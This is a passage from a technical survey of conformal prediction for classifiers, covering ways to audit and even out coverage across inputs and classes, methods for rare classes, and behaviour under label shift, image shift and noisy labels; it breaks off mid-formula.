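| Dataset | Absolute version, LAC | Absolute version, APS | KL version, LAC | KL version, APS |
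|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 points | 7.2 points | 0.028 | −0.017 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7 points | 4.1 points | 0.409 | 0.191 |
| FashionMNIST | 9.8 points | 16.5 points | −0.068 | −0.260 |
| MNIST | 14.5 points | 15.0 points | −0.187 | −0.216 |

All eight gains in the absolute version are positive, and Braun and colleagues conclude that both methods are far from equal coverage. Part of the deviation is unavoidable, because a set built without random numbers covers an unambiguous image either always or never. Its coverage therefore differs from a 90% target by at least ten points, even with a perfect classifier. Most MNIST digits are unambiguous, so this may explain much of the result there. For such data, Braun and colleagues suggest comparing coverage with a target that varies between inputs, which the user would have to specify.

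The absolute version shows larger deviations for APS than for LAC on every dataset, the reverse of what Romano and colleagues found in their simulations. A likely reason is that u is fixed at 1, which makes the top label's score its entire predicted probability. With a threshold of 0.95, an image whose top label has a probability of 0.98 gets an empty set, so the clearest images can have zero coverage. Braun and colleagues stopped training their networks early because more accurate ones would have produced many empty sets with either score.

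Five of the eight KL gains are negative, although the absolute version gave large deviations for most of the same sets. The logarithmic loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the second classifier was probably overconfident. An auditor using only the KL version on MNIST would have found no sign of a problem.

On CIFAR-100, the two versions rank the methods in opposite orders. Braun and colleagues attribute this to LAC's larger number of empty sets. At a 90% target, the KL divergence is 2.30 for an input with zero coverage but only 0.11 for one with full coverage, so empty sets dominate the average. LAC's two figures also differ too much for both to be close to the truth. At any target between 50% and 95%, an average divergence of 0.409 requires a mean absolute deviation of at least 13 points. If the KL estimate is right, the absolute gain of 0.7 points is far below the true deviation.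 Each gain is only a lower bound, so a smaller gain does not necessarily mean more even coverage.

### Estimating coverage at each input

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a second classifier to predict hits, but they use its predictions as direct estimates of point-wise coverage. They first adjust the predictions to match observed hit frequencies. Their index, computed on m audit examples, is

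(1/m) Σ_i |h(x_i) − (1 − α)|.

The results are averages over five runs of the procedure, each on a different random split of the data. Like the absolute version of ERT, the index separates into one part for coverage shortfalls and one for excess coverage.

The index and ERT respond differently to errors in the second classifier. Suppose coverage is 90% everywhere, but the classifier's predictions are three points too high at some inputs and three points too low at the others. The index is then three points, although the true deviation is zero. The expected gain is zero in the absolute version of ERT and slightly negative in the squared version. A high index can therefore occur even when coverage is uniform, as can a high coverage gap in small groups.

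Zhou and colleagues prove that the index approaches the true mean deviation as the data grow, under two assumptions. The second classifier's largest error over all inputs must shrink to zero, and the conformal method's point-wise coverage must converge as its own training set grows. An auditor cannot confirm the first assumption from the test data alone, because the second classifier could be badly wrong in a region with no test examples.

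The assumption may still be reasonable in some applications, because coverage can be simpler than the outcome. For example, suppose demand for rental bicycles depends on the weather in a complicated way, but a model has learned this relation and its errors vary equally at all times. Intervals of constant length then have the same coverage everywhere, which is easy for a second classifier to learn. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, for an arbitrary conformal method, learning the coverage at each input can be as hard as learning the full distribution of outcomes.

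They tested the index in four simulations with numerical outcomes, using 2,000 examples each, half of them for the audit. They used the index to rank nine ways of constructing intervals and compared this ranking with one based on exact coverage. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.90, where 1 means identical orders. It fell sharply in a simulation with a nonlinear relation when the second classifier was logistic regression, which can learn only a linear boundary. They suggest using at least 800 examples for standard regression tasks.

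On nine real datasets, all with numerical outcomes, the method's predicted chances of a hit closely matched the observed frequencies, usually with an average error below one percentage point. This shows that the predictions are calibrated, but they could still be wrong at individual inputs.

The most concrete result comes from data on hourly bicycle rentals. Constant-length intervals had average coverage close to the 90% target, but the second classifier predicted much lower coverage during commuting hours, when demand is harder to forecast. Counting how often the intervals contained the true value at each hour showed broadly the same pattern.

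Colombo estimates the variance of point-wise coverage across inputs from the share of hits among each input's nearest neighbours. If average coverage is on target, the squared version of ERT is a lower bound on this variance. Colombo compared four conformal methods on CIFAR-10 and on Forest Cover Type, where the task is to predict the type of forest on a plot of land. The target coverage was 95%, and the table gives averages over ten random splits.

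| Method | CIFAR-10: variance | CIFAR-10: set size | Forest Cover Type: variance | Forest Cover Type: set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic split conformal | 0.007 | 5.1 | 0.010 | 1.9 |
| Locally weighted | 0.008 | 4.9 | 0.009 | 2.0 |
| Normalised scores | 0.007 | 7.4 | 0.009 | 3.8 |
| RAPS | 0.007 | 5.4 | 0.008 | 2.1 |

The variances hardly differ between methods, and most of the differences are no larger than the standard deviation across random splits (0.001 to 0.002). Even the locally weighted method, which gives more weight to calibration examples near the input, shows no clear improvement.

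With about eight neighbours per image, chance contributes roughly 0.006 to the CIFAR-10 figures. This leaves only about 0.001 for real differences in coverage, or a standard deviation of about three percentage points. If the estimates for Forest Cover Type also used about eight neighbours, the remainder there is between 0.002 and 0.004, or a standard deviation of four to six points. Both remainders are probably too low, because averaging over neighbours hides differences among those neighbours.

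The same noise would have the opposite effect on the squared version of ERT. If the neighbours' share of hits served as the second classifier on CIFAR-10, its random error of about 0.006 would exceed the 0.001 of detectable unevenness. The expected gain would be about −0.005, so the auditor would detect no unevenness.

Colombo's guarantee also requires a known limit on the error of these coverage estimates, which Colombo sets to zero in the experiments. The CIFAR-10 sets contain about five or more of the ten labels, whereas Dabah and Tirer's APS sets on the same dataset averaged little more than one label at a 90% target. Colombo's classifier was evidently much weaker, so the variance measured with it may not apply to a well-trained network.

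## Experiments with methods that aim for more even coverage

None of the four methods in Colombo's comparison clearly evened out coverage across inputs. Other researchers choose in advance the groups across which coverage should be even, and many choose classes. Every test example has a class label, so researchers can measure coverage for each class directly if they have enough examples of it.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) applied split conformal prediction to 50,000 ImageNet images with a coverage target of 90%. Average coverage was 89.8%, but the prediction sets contained the true label for 50.8% of water jug images, compared with 99.2% of flamingo images. Even with only 50 test images per class, the standard error would be about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the low coverage for water jugs.

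### A separate threshold for each class

One remedy, which Ding and colleagues credit to Vovk, is to run split conformal prediction once per class. Let n_y be the number of calibration examples whose true label is y. The threshold t̂_y for this class is the k_y-th smallest of their scores, where

k_y = ⌈(n_y + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

and the prediction set compares each label with its own threshold:

C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ t̂_y }.

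This guarantees class-wise coverage of at least 1 − α for every class. The proof applies the earlier ranking argument within one class, since a new example with true label y is exchangeable with the n_y calibration examples of that class. The other classes' thresholds determine which wrong labels enter the set, but they don't affect the probability that it contains y.

Separate thresholds for each class work poorly when a class has few examples. With eight examples and a target of 90%, k_y is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9. There is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set includes the class. As with separate thresholds for each input, a finite threshold requires at least nine examples at 90% and 19 at 95%. With nine to 18 examples, the threshold at 90% is the largest score in the class, so one unusual photograph can raise it enough to include the class in nearly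 every set.

When Ding and colleagues drew an average of ten calibration examples per class on ImageNet, the prediction sets grew to a measured average of 354 labels. With random draws, about a third of the 1,000 classes have fewer than nine examples, which puts some 330 labels into every set.

Class-wise coverage can also be far from the target with a particular calibration set, because the guarantee is for the average over calibration sets. If a class has ten calibration examples, its coverage is below 80% with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Among 1,000 such classes, about 107 would have less than 80% coverage, even though the guarantee holds for all of them.

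### Thresholds shared by similar classes

Ding and colleagues therefore let classes with similar scores share a threshold:

1. On one part of the calibration set, compute several percentiles of the true label's score for each class, from the 50th to the 90th.
2. Group classes with similar percentiles into clusters. Put classes with too few examples into a leftover group.
3. On the rest of the calibration set, compute one threshold per cluster from all of its examples. The leftover group gets the ordinary threshold, computed from all classes together.

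The usual ranking argument guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α within each cluster, except for the leftover group. The guarantee for single classes is weaker. If the cumulative score distributions of any two classes in a cluster differ by at most ε at every threshold, then their coverages also differ by at most ε. Since the cluster's average coverage is at least 1 − α, each class has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. In practice, ε is unknown. With 20 examples of a class, the share of scores below a given threshold has a standard error of about seven points, so 20 examples are too few to confirm that ε is small.

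The table shows results with the LAC score and a 90% target. The gap is the average distance between a class's measured coverage and 90%, in percentage points. For iNaturalist, the classes are 663 families of species with at least 250 images each.

| Dataset | Calibration examples per class | One threshold: gap, size | Per class: gap, size | Clustered: gap, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354.4 | 4.9, 2.5 |
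| ImageNet | 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| ImageNet | 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |
| iNaturalist | 20 | 7.0, 3.1 | 7.8, 364.0 | 6.4, 3.4 |
| iNaturalist | 75 | 7.0, 3.2 | 4.8, 55.3 | 5.3, 3.8 |

With 75 examples per class, clustering almost halved the coverage gap on ImageNet while adding less than one label per image. Separate thresholds did equally well on coverage but needed larger sets. On iNaturalist, where some families are much rarer than others, separate thresholds had a slightly smaller gap than clustering but returned 55 labels, compared with four for clustering.

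With 1,000 classes and a random draw that averages 20 examples per class, Ding and colleagues' rule uses about 93% of the labelled calibration data to form the clusters. It forms only about four clusters, because the number depends on the size of the rarest class. So a few different thresholds were enough to cut the gap from 5.2 to 3.9 points.

Based on these experiments, Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than ten calibration examples, and clustering when most have about 20 to 75. They consider a separate threshold for each class a good choice once even the rarest class has about 100 examples. With 1,000 classes, that requires at least 100,000 labelled examples not used in training.

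A different score can also narrow the gap. With a single threshold on ImageNet, APS had a gap of 2.6 points, smaller than the gap for LAC with clustering at any sample size in the table. But its sets averaged about 26 labels, while RAPS had a gap of 3.0 points with an average of 5.1 labels. Adding clustering to APS narrowed its gap only slightly, from 2.6 to 2.2 points with 75 examples per class.

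### When most classes are rare

Many real collections have far fewer examples of most classes than these methods need. Pl@ntNet-300K, a set of photographs from a plant identification app, has thousands of images of some species and a handful of others. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, propose a more modest aim for such data, the plain average of the class-wise coverages over all K classes:

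(1/K) Σ_y P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y).

Macro-coverage gives every class equal weight, whereas average coverage weights each class by its frequency. A species with five photographs therefore counts as much toward macro-coverage as one with 5,000.

The smallest sets for this aim follow from Bayes' rule. Let π_y be the share of class y in the data. Including label y at input x adds one to the size of the set there and p(y|x)/π_y to the class-averaged coverage, apart from the constant 1/K. The best rule therefore keeps every label whose ratio p(y|x)/π_y exceeds a single cut-off, whereas the threshold set applies its cut-off to p(y|x). Suppose a common species makes up 10% of the data and has probability 0.3 for some photograph, while a rare one makes up 0.01% and has probability 0.01. The ratios are 3 and 100, so the rare species enters the set first.

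Ding, Fermanian and Salmon use −q(y|x)/π_y as the score, with π_y estimated from the training labels, and run ordinary split conformal prediction. This method still guarantees only average coverage. The table gives their results for the 1,081 species of Pl@ntNet-300K at a 90% coverage target.

| Method | Average size | Species with at most 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, LAC | 1.57 | 421 |
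| One threshold, prevalence-adjusted score | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate threshold per species | 780 | 0 |

One additional label per photograph cut the number of badly covered species by more than half. The counts are rough because 69% of the species have fewer than ten test images. For example, a species with a true coverage of 80% and two test images has a 36% chance of appearing in the last column. The researchers report similar aggregate measures on a reduced version of the data with 100 test images per species.

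The same score can be adjusted to raise coverage of chosen classes. When Ding, Fermanian and Salmon multiplied the ratio by a larger weight for 33 species at risk of extinction, coverage of those species rose. The prediction sets grew only slightly, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change.

They also tried blending the two kinds of threshold. For each class, the blended threshold is τ times the class's own threshold plus (1 − τ) times the common one, with infinite thresholds replaced by 1, the largest possible LAC score. The set can leave out the true label only if that label's score exceeds its class's own threshold or the common one. Each of these events has probability at most α, so average coverage is at least 1 − 2α. In the experiments, it stayed close to 1 − α.

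Lowering τ from 1 to 0.99 shrank the average set on Pl@ntNet from 780 labels to 7.6, and on the 8,142 species of iNaturalist from 7,430 to 55.8. This small change has a large effect because classifiers give most rare species a probability near zero. Suppose a rare species has a threshold of 1 and the shared threshold is 0.9. At τ = 0.99, the blended threshold is 0.999, so the species needs a predicted probability of at least 0.001 to enter a set, which keeps it out of nearly all sets.

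*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) also presents a method meant to reduce the difference in coverage between common and rare classes. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber write in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) that this method, too, guarantees only average coverage.

### A guarantee for the average over classes

Bhattacharyya and colleagues guarantee class-averaged coverage rather than only aiming for it. They give each class a total weight of 1/K, divided equally among its calibration examples. The threshold is the lowest value for which the examples with scores at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α′, where α′ is slightly smaller than α.

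The small correction comes from the proof. A new example of class y is exchangeable with the n_y calibration examples of the same class. Swapping it with one of them moves a weight of only 1/(K n_y), so it can lower the guaranteed coverage by no more than that amount. The method therefore sets

α′ = α − max_y 1/(K n_y),

where the maximum is over classes with at least one example. With 330 classes the correction is at most 0.3 percentage points, even if some class has a single example. Separate thresholds would need at least nine examples of every class to avoid infinite thresholds at 90%.

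The method still includes classes that have no calibration examples and treats their scores as infinite. If more than about a tenth of the classes have no examples, a 90% target forces the method to return every label. Users may lower the weights of these classes after seeing how many examples each class has, but this weakens the guarantee for them, and a weight of zero removes it.

The experiments used reduced versions of both datasets, with 330 species from Pl@ntNet and 857 from iNaturalist. The table shows the iNaturalist results at a 90% target.

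| Threshold | Score | Class-averaged coverage | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, ordinary | LAC | 89.4% | 10.1 |
| One, ordinary | Prevalence-adjusted | 89.8% | 7.2 |
| Separate for each class | LAC | 94.0% | 206.4 |
| One, class-weighted | LAC | 90.1% | 11.3 |
| One, class-weighted | Prevalence-adjusted | 90.1% | 7.5 |

The ordinary threshold was already close to the target, since the most common species in this version is only ten times as common as the rarest. Weighting makes more difference when the user cares most about rare classes. On Pl@ntNet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues counted the 33 rarest species ten times as much as the others, so those 33 made up just over half of the total weight. With LAC, weighted coverage was 65.6% for the ordinary threshold and 90.1% for the weighted threshold.

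The guarantee has the same weakness as average coverage, but at the level of classes, because it permits zero coverage for one class in ten if all the others have 100%. The researchers accept this to keep the sets small enough to be useful. At a target of 95% on iNaturalist, using a separate threshold for each species produced sets containing 827 of the 857 labels, so nearly every species evidently had fewer than the 19 examples that a finite threshold requires.

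### Thresholds that vary with the input

Class thresholds don't help when a patient's age or history makes the classifier unreliable. The threshold then has to depend on the input. Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès devised a method with input-dependent thresholds that still has an exact guarantee. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) restate and build on this method in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*.

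Let Z be 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 if it does not. Point-wise coverage of exactly 1 − α at almost every input is equivalent to the condition

E[ f(X) × (Z − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every weighting f of the inputs.

If f is 1 everywhere, this condition requires average coverage. If f is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for everyone else, it requires average coverage among those patients. No useful method can satisfy the condition for every f, so Gibbs, Cherian and Candès require it only for a family of functions that the user chooses, such as one for each of 20 overlapping patient groups.

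Quantile regression finds the thresholds by fitting a function g(x) to the calibration scores. If the true label's score s is above g(x), the loss is (1 − α)(s − g(x)), and if it is below, the loss is α(g(x) − s). With α = 0.1, a threshold that is too low gives nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount. Raising a constant threshold by a small amount d lowers the loss by 0.9d for each score above it and raises the loss by 0.1d for each score below it. These changes balance when a tenth of the scores lie above the threshold, so the best constant is the usual 90% threshold.

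The function g can instead have one adjustable coefficient per group, with each input's threshold equal to the sum of its groups' coefficients. The same balance must then hold for each coefficient, so about a tenth of the scores in every group lie above their thresholds, even when groups overlap.

Fitting the threshold to the calibration data alone would overfit them slightly. The exact method therefore includes the new input in the fit, using the candidate label's score in place of the unknown true label's score, and keeps the candidate if its score is at or below the fitted threshold. This treats all n + 1 examples alike, as in the original ranking argument, but requires a new calculation for each candidate label.

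For independent examples and scores without jumps, a family with d coefficients satisfies

|E[ f(X) × (Z − (1 − α)) ]| ≤ d/(n + 1) × E[ max_i |f(X_i)| ].

For a group G, this limits the difference between coverage and the target to d/((n + 1)P(X ∈ G)). With ten coefficients (d = 10), 10,000 calibration examples and a group that makes up 5% of inputs, the limit is two percentage points. With 1,000 examples it is 20 points, which is too loose to be useful at a 90% target. Kaur and colleagues use a version without random numbers, which keeps group coverage at or above the target but may exceed it by more.

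Using a separate threshold for each kind of input can correct uneven coverage without changing the classifier. In the earlier example, an overconfident model predicted (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) for two equally common kinds of input. A single APS threshold gave 100% coverage for one kind and 90% for the other, with an average of 1.63 labels per input. With separate thresholds, both kinds have 95% coverage and the average falls to 1.44 labels, because the method stops adding a useless second label to the easy inputs. But the user must have a feature that separates the two kinds, and must think of using it.

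### Targeting confident mistakes

Useful groups are hard to name for photographs. Kaur and colleagues looked for a general sign that coverage will fail. They found that when the classifier's top label was wrong, coverage fell as the classifier's confidence in that label rose.

The score explains much of this pattern. Their version of APS scores each label by the total probability of the labels ranked above it, so the second label's score is the classifier's confidence in the first. If that confidence is 0.97 and the threshold is 0.95, the set contains only the top label, so it misses the true label whenever the top label is wrong.

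Whether the top label is wrong is unknown at test time, so Kaur and colleagues use a proxy, the trust score from earlier work by Jiang and others. The trust score is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of any other class, divided by the distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class. If the network labels a photograph "cat", but the nearest training example from another class is a dog half as far away as the nearest cat, the trust score is 0.5 and the prediction is suspect.

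The researchers then let the threshold vary with confidence and trust. They state as a formal result that coverage is at least 1 − α for every combination of a confidence band and a trust band. However, each function in that result is only the sum of a term for the confidence band and a term for the trust band, so the theorem of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès gives coverage for each confidence band and each trust band, but not for each combination. With two bands of each kind and all four combinations equally common, coverage of 100%, 80%, 80% and 100% could satisfy the theorem's guarantee at a 90% target, because each band averages 90%. The experiments use polynomials in confidence and trust instead of bands, so even the guarantee for single bands does not apply to them.

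The table compares a single threshold, a separate threshold for each combination of bands, and the polynomial method. The gap is the average distance between coverage and 90% over the combinations. Places365 contains photographs of scenes, and "LT" marks versions in which most classes are rare.

| Dataset | One threshold: gap, size | Separate bands: gap, size | Polynomial: gap, size |
|---|---|---|---|
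| ImageNet | 6.4, 4.3 | 8.0, 7.2 | 4.4, 22.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | 4.5, 50.4 | 3.0, 46.6 | 2.2, 58.6 |
| Places365 | 5.8, 14.2 | 2.4, 12.8 | 4.4, 16.0 |
| Places365-LT | 5.6, 43.5 | 4.6, 38.5 | 1.7, 37.1 |

The polynomial method narrowed the coverage gap on all four datasets, and on Places365-LT it also made the prediction sets smaller. On ImageNet the sets grew fivefold, although Kaur and colleagues write that the method's sets are not significantly larger than those from a single threshold. On Places365, the simpler method of separate bands produced a smaller gap and smaller sets than the polynomial method.

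These gaps also favour the new methods because those methods set their thresholds using the same two quantities. Other measures show less improvement. The coverage gap across classes fell from 7.2 to 6.0 points on ImageNet, barely changed on Places365 and rose slightly on Places365-LT. Among images that lie close together in the network's feature space, the polynomial method generally had more even coverage than the alternatives.

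The results on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions, were inconclusive. Coverage for the worst-covered skin type rose from 86% to 87%, and the average coverage gap between skin types fell from 1.88 to 1.73 percentage points, but both changes are about the size of the standard errors. The prediction sets grew from 27 labels to 30.

### Information that the softmax discards

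All the scores so far depend on the predicted probabilities, which don't reflect the overall level of the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so a network may produce much larger logits for a familiar picture than for a strange one and still assign the same confidence to both.

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, recover this information with the quantity

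E(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)),

which is the negative of what physicists call the free energy. In their example from CIFAR-100, a network had a confidence of 1.0 in one image and 0.998 in another. It was right about the first, but for the second it ranked the true label 27th. The values of E were 32.5 and 14.1.

The method multiplies each label's score by a smooth function of E that is close to E when E is large. This is equivalent to dividing the threshold by the same factor, so the second image gets a threshold about 2.3 times as high as the first image's, and therefore a larger set. The average coverage guarantee holds, as it does for any other score.

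For APS on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-56, the prediction sets shrank more at higher coverage targets. The average set went from 3.17 labels to 3.16 at 90% coverage, from 6.91 to 6.49 at 95%, and from 25.8 to 22.9 at 99%. RAPS sets shrank more than APS sets at 99%, from 30.9 labels to 23.6.

Smaller sets at the same average coverage indicate that E carries useful information about difficulty, but they alone are not evidence of more even coverage, since LAC produces small sets by covering hard inputs less often. Akhavan Attar and colleagues also prove that E is higher on average for easier images, but only for a classifier trained to convergence on representative data. Training with cross-entropy does not directly reward any particular overall level of the logits, so how well E tracks difficulty may vary between networks.

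Kazantsev and colleagues' cumulative mass calibration chooses a temperature for each image, but it changes the predicted probabilities more than the prediction sets. Suppose APS must add labels until their predicted probabilities total 0.97 to reach 90% average coverage. The method then raises an image's temperature until the probabilities of the labels in its conformal set total about 0.9. The sets in this example stay about the same, so coverage is no more even than before.

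### Better thresholds or better probabilities?

A developer with a limited number of labelled examples can use them for calibration, to fit more thresholds, or for training, to improve the probabilities. None of these experiments directly compares the two uses on the same data.

How well thresholds work depends on how the classifier ranks the labels. A threshold that varies with the input changes how many of the top-ranked labels are included, but not their order. If a network ranks "water jug" 40th for a photograph of a water jug, the set must contain 40 labels to include it, while a better network might need only one. Class thresholds can move a label up the ranking, but they apply the same rule to every image. In the example with two kinds of input, separate thresholds worked so well because the model ranked the labels correctly and only its probabilities were wrong.

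The main evidence on changing the classifier comes from *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data* (Kasa, Lowe and Taylor, 2026). Ordinary training computes the loss for one image at a time. The paper's method adds up the logits of three images, two from one class and one from another, and the loss is low if the summed logits are highest for the class with two images. This discourages overconfidence, and Kasa et al. expect it to help most with rare classes. Each training step takes 36% longer, but the method needs no more labelled data.

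They trained four networks on Pl@ntNet-300K with each loss and built LAC sets with a target of 90% average coverage. With ordinary cross-entropy, class-averaged coverage was only 56.1%, with 3.1 labels per set. The new loss raised it to 67.0% with 3.4 labels per set, while label smoothing reached 59.8% with 3.1. On BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect images, the new loss raised class-averaged coverage from 77.9% to 80.5% and made the sets slightly smaller.

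An improvement of 11 points for 0.3 extra labels is large, but 67% is still far from 90%, and even 67% is not guaranteed on new data. The prevalence-adjusted score of Ding, Fermanian and Salmon also improved coverage for rare species on Pl@ntNet without extra labelled data. They used different networks and measures, so the two gains cannot be compared directly.

Improving the thresholds seems to help more than improving the classifier or its score when the classifier already ranks labels well and every class has plenty of calibration examples. On ImageNet with 75 examples per class, clustering nearly halved the coverage gap while adding an average of 0.8 labels to each prediction set. When most classes are rare, there are too few examples to fit their thresholds, and improving the classifier or its score looks more promising. For single inputs, there is too little evidence to favour either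 approach, since the polynomial thresholds of Kaur and colleagues helped on some measures but made prediction sets five times as large on ImageNet.

The class-weighted threshold and the prevalence-adjusted score also work well together, because conformal guarantees hold for any score. In the iNaturalist experiment of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the class-weighted threshold gave 90.1% class-averaged coverage with either LAC or the prevalence-adjusted score. Switching from LAC to the prevalence-adjusted score reduced the average set size from 11.3 labels to 7.5.

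## Evidence from shifted data and from practical use

The methods so far assume that new inputs come from the same population as the calibration set. In practice, a classifier soon receives inputs from other populations, such as patients from another hospital, images from a new scanner or questions on a different subject. The proof of average coverage requires the new scores to be exchangeable with the calibration scores. After such a shift they no longer are, so even the average guarantee no longer holds.

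### When class frequencies change

In the simplest kind of change, called label shift, some classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class still look the same. For example, a disease might spread while its symptoms stay the same. With a fixed threshold, coverage within each class stays the same, but average coverage changes because it weights the classes by their new frequencies.

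Suppose a clinic calibrates its prediction sets to a target of 90% coverage on patients of whom 10% are ill, and the sets contain the true label for 92% of healthy patients and 72% of ill patients.

| Population | Share who are ill | Coverage, healthy | Coverage, ill | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration set | 10% | 92% | 72% | 90% |
| Specialist clinic | 50% | 92% | 72% | 82% |
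| Screening programme | 1% | 92% | 72% | 91.8% |

Coverage can differ enough between classes that a change in class proportions noticeably changes the average. *Robust Prediction-Reliability Assessment in Biomedical Sensing and Classification Under Data Scarcity* (2026) reports 90.0% average coverage on 4,900 images from PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, but 84.2% for one class and 92.0% for the other. With the same coverage in each class, the average would be 85.0% if nine in ten images came from the class with lower coverage.

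Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, correct for this by reweighting the calibration examples. If class y had share π_y in the old data and has share π′_y in the new, each of its examples gets the weight

w_y = π′_y / π_y.

To test a candidate label y, the method adds an example with weight w_y and the highest possible score. The threshold is the lowest value for which the examples scoring at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction.

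For the specialist clinic, healthy patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and ill ones a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, so one ill patient counts as much as nine healthy ones. The correction makes the threshold less precise. With 900 healthy and 100 ill calibration patients, the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 360 instead of 1,000.

Podkopaev and Ramdas prove that this restores average coverage of at least 1 − α if the weights are exactly right, the distribution of inputs within each class has not changed, and every class in the new data also occurs in the old. In practice the new class frequencies are unknown, but one can estimate them without new labels. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. If it flags 45% of patients at a new clinic, half of the clinic's patients must be ill, since 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10% = 45%. With estimated weights,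 the guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

In one simulation, the shares of three classes changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%. Ordinary conformal sets missed the target coverage even though the classifier was optimal for the original data, while both exact and estimated weights restored coverage. On real wine quality data, estimated weights did slightly worse than exact ones. Separate thresholds for each class make weights unnecessary because their guarantee holds whatever the class frequencies, but they require enough calibration examples of every class.

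When the mix of inputs changes but the label probabilities at each input do not, a similar correction weights each calibration example by how common its input is in the new data relative to the calibration data. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* (2026) tried this when transferring a classifier of pancreatic cancer subtypes to another group of patients. Coverage was 84.7% with or without the weights, against a target of 95%. The relation between input and label had probably changed as well, which reweighting inputs cannot correct.

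### Photographs, sketches and vision-language models

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, measured what happens when the images themselves change. They tested three vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. They set the APS threshold on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with a target of 90%, and applied it unchanged to four other collections, including ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same classes), ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they had fooled an earlier classifier). ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes each, so they calibrated separately for those classes.

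| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

On ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 drawings of each of the 1,000 classes, coverage was only four points short overall, but some classes did far worse. For each model, the prediction sets for the worst class never contained the true label, and between 10% and 12% of classes had less than 70% coverage. Chance does not explain this, because if every class had a true coverage of 90%, at least one of the 1,000 classes would measure below 70% in only about one test in 40.

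Average coverage stayed high because the sets contained the true label for 97% to 99% of the sketches that the model classified correctly. For misclassified sketches, coverage was only 65% to 75%. In the worst classes, the model was usually wrong and typically ranked the true label between fifth and ninth.

A developer could not have identified these classes from the photographs. A class's coverage on sketches had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but less than 0.2 with the model's accuracy, confidence or coverage on photographs of it. Thresholds learned from photographs therefore did not help, as the results for CLIP show.

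| Method | Data from sketches | Average coverage | Lowest class | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate class thresholds | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered thresholds | None | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Separate class thresholds | Labelled | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT, which uses unlabelled sketches to realign the model's scores, almost restored average coverage but not coverage of the worst class. Only labelled sketches restored that, to 75%. The remaining gap may not be a real failure, since the lowest of 1,000 classes would measure about 74% by chance if all had a true coverage of 90% and 50 test images each. However, this method needs many labels. With 15 per class, or 15,000 in total, coverage of the worst class was still only about 53%.

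Larger models were more accurate on sketches, but between 10% and 13% of classes still had less than 70% coverage. Such failures also occur without shift. On ordinary photographs, APS with one threshold covered the worst class only about 20% of the time. On Stanford Cars, a collection of images of 196 car models, CLIP had 90% coverage on average but 18% for the worst class, even though the calibration and test images came from the same collection.

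Average coverage is much easier to restore. Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated their ImageNet experiment on ImageNet-V2, using 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 others for testing. Average coverage was within about 0.2 points of 90% for APS and RAPS with all nine networks. The new images were harder, so the sets grew. ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, while its average APS set grew from 10.4 labels to 27.2 and its average RAPS set from 2.11 to 5.69. The test set had only about five images per class, too few to show whether coverage had collapsed for any class.

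### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Recalibration needs new labels, some of which may be wrong. A wrong label usually gets a high score because it fits the image badly, and high scores raise the threshold. The sets then become larger than necessary and cover the true labels more often than the target rate. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) finds that this typically happens and argues that users can safely use conformal prediction with noisy labels, except in a few cases of adversarial errors.

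If we know how often labels are wrong, we can correct the threshold. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a simple model, in which a fraction β of labels are replaced by one of the K classes at random. For a threshold t,

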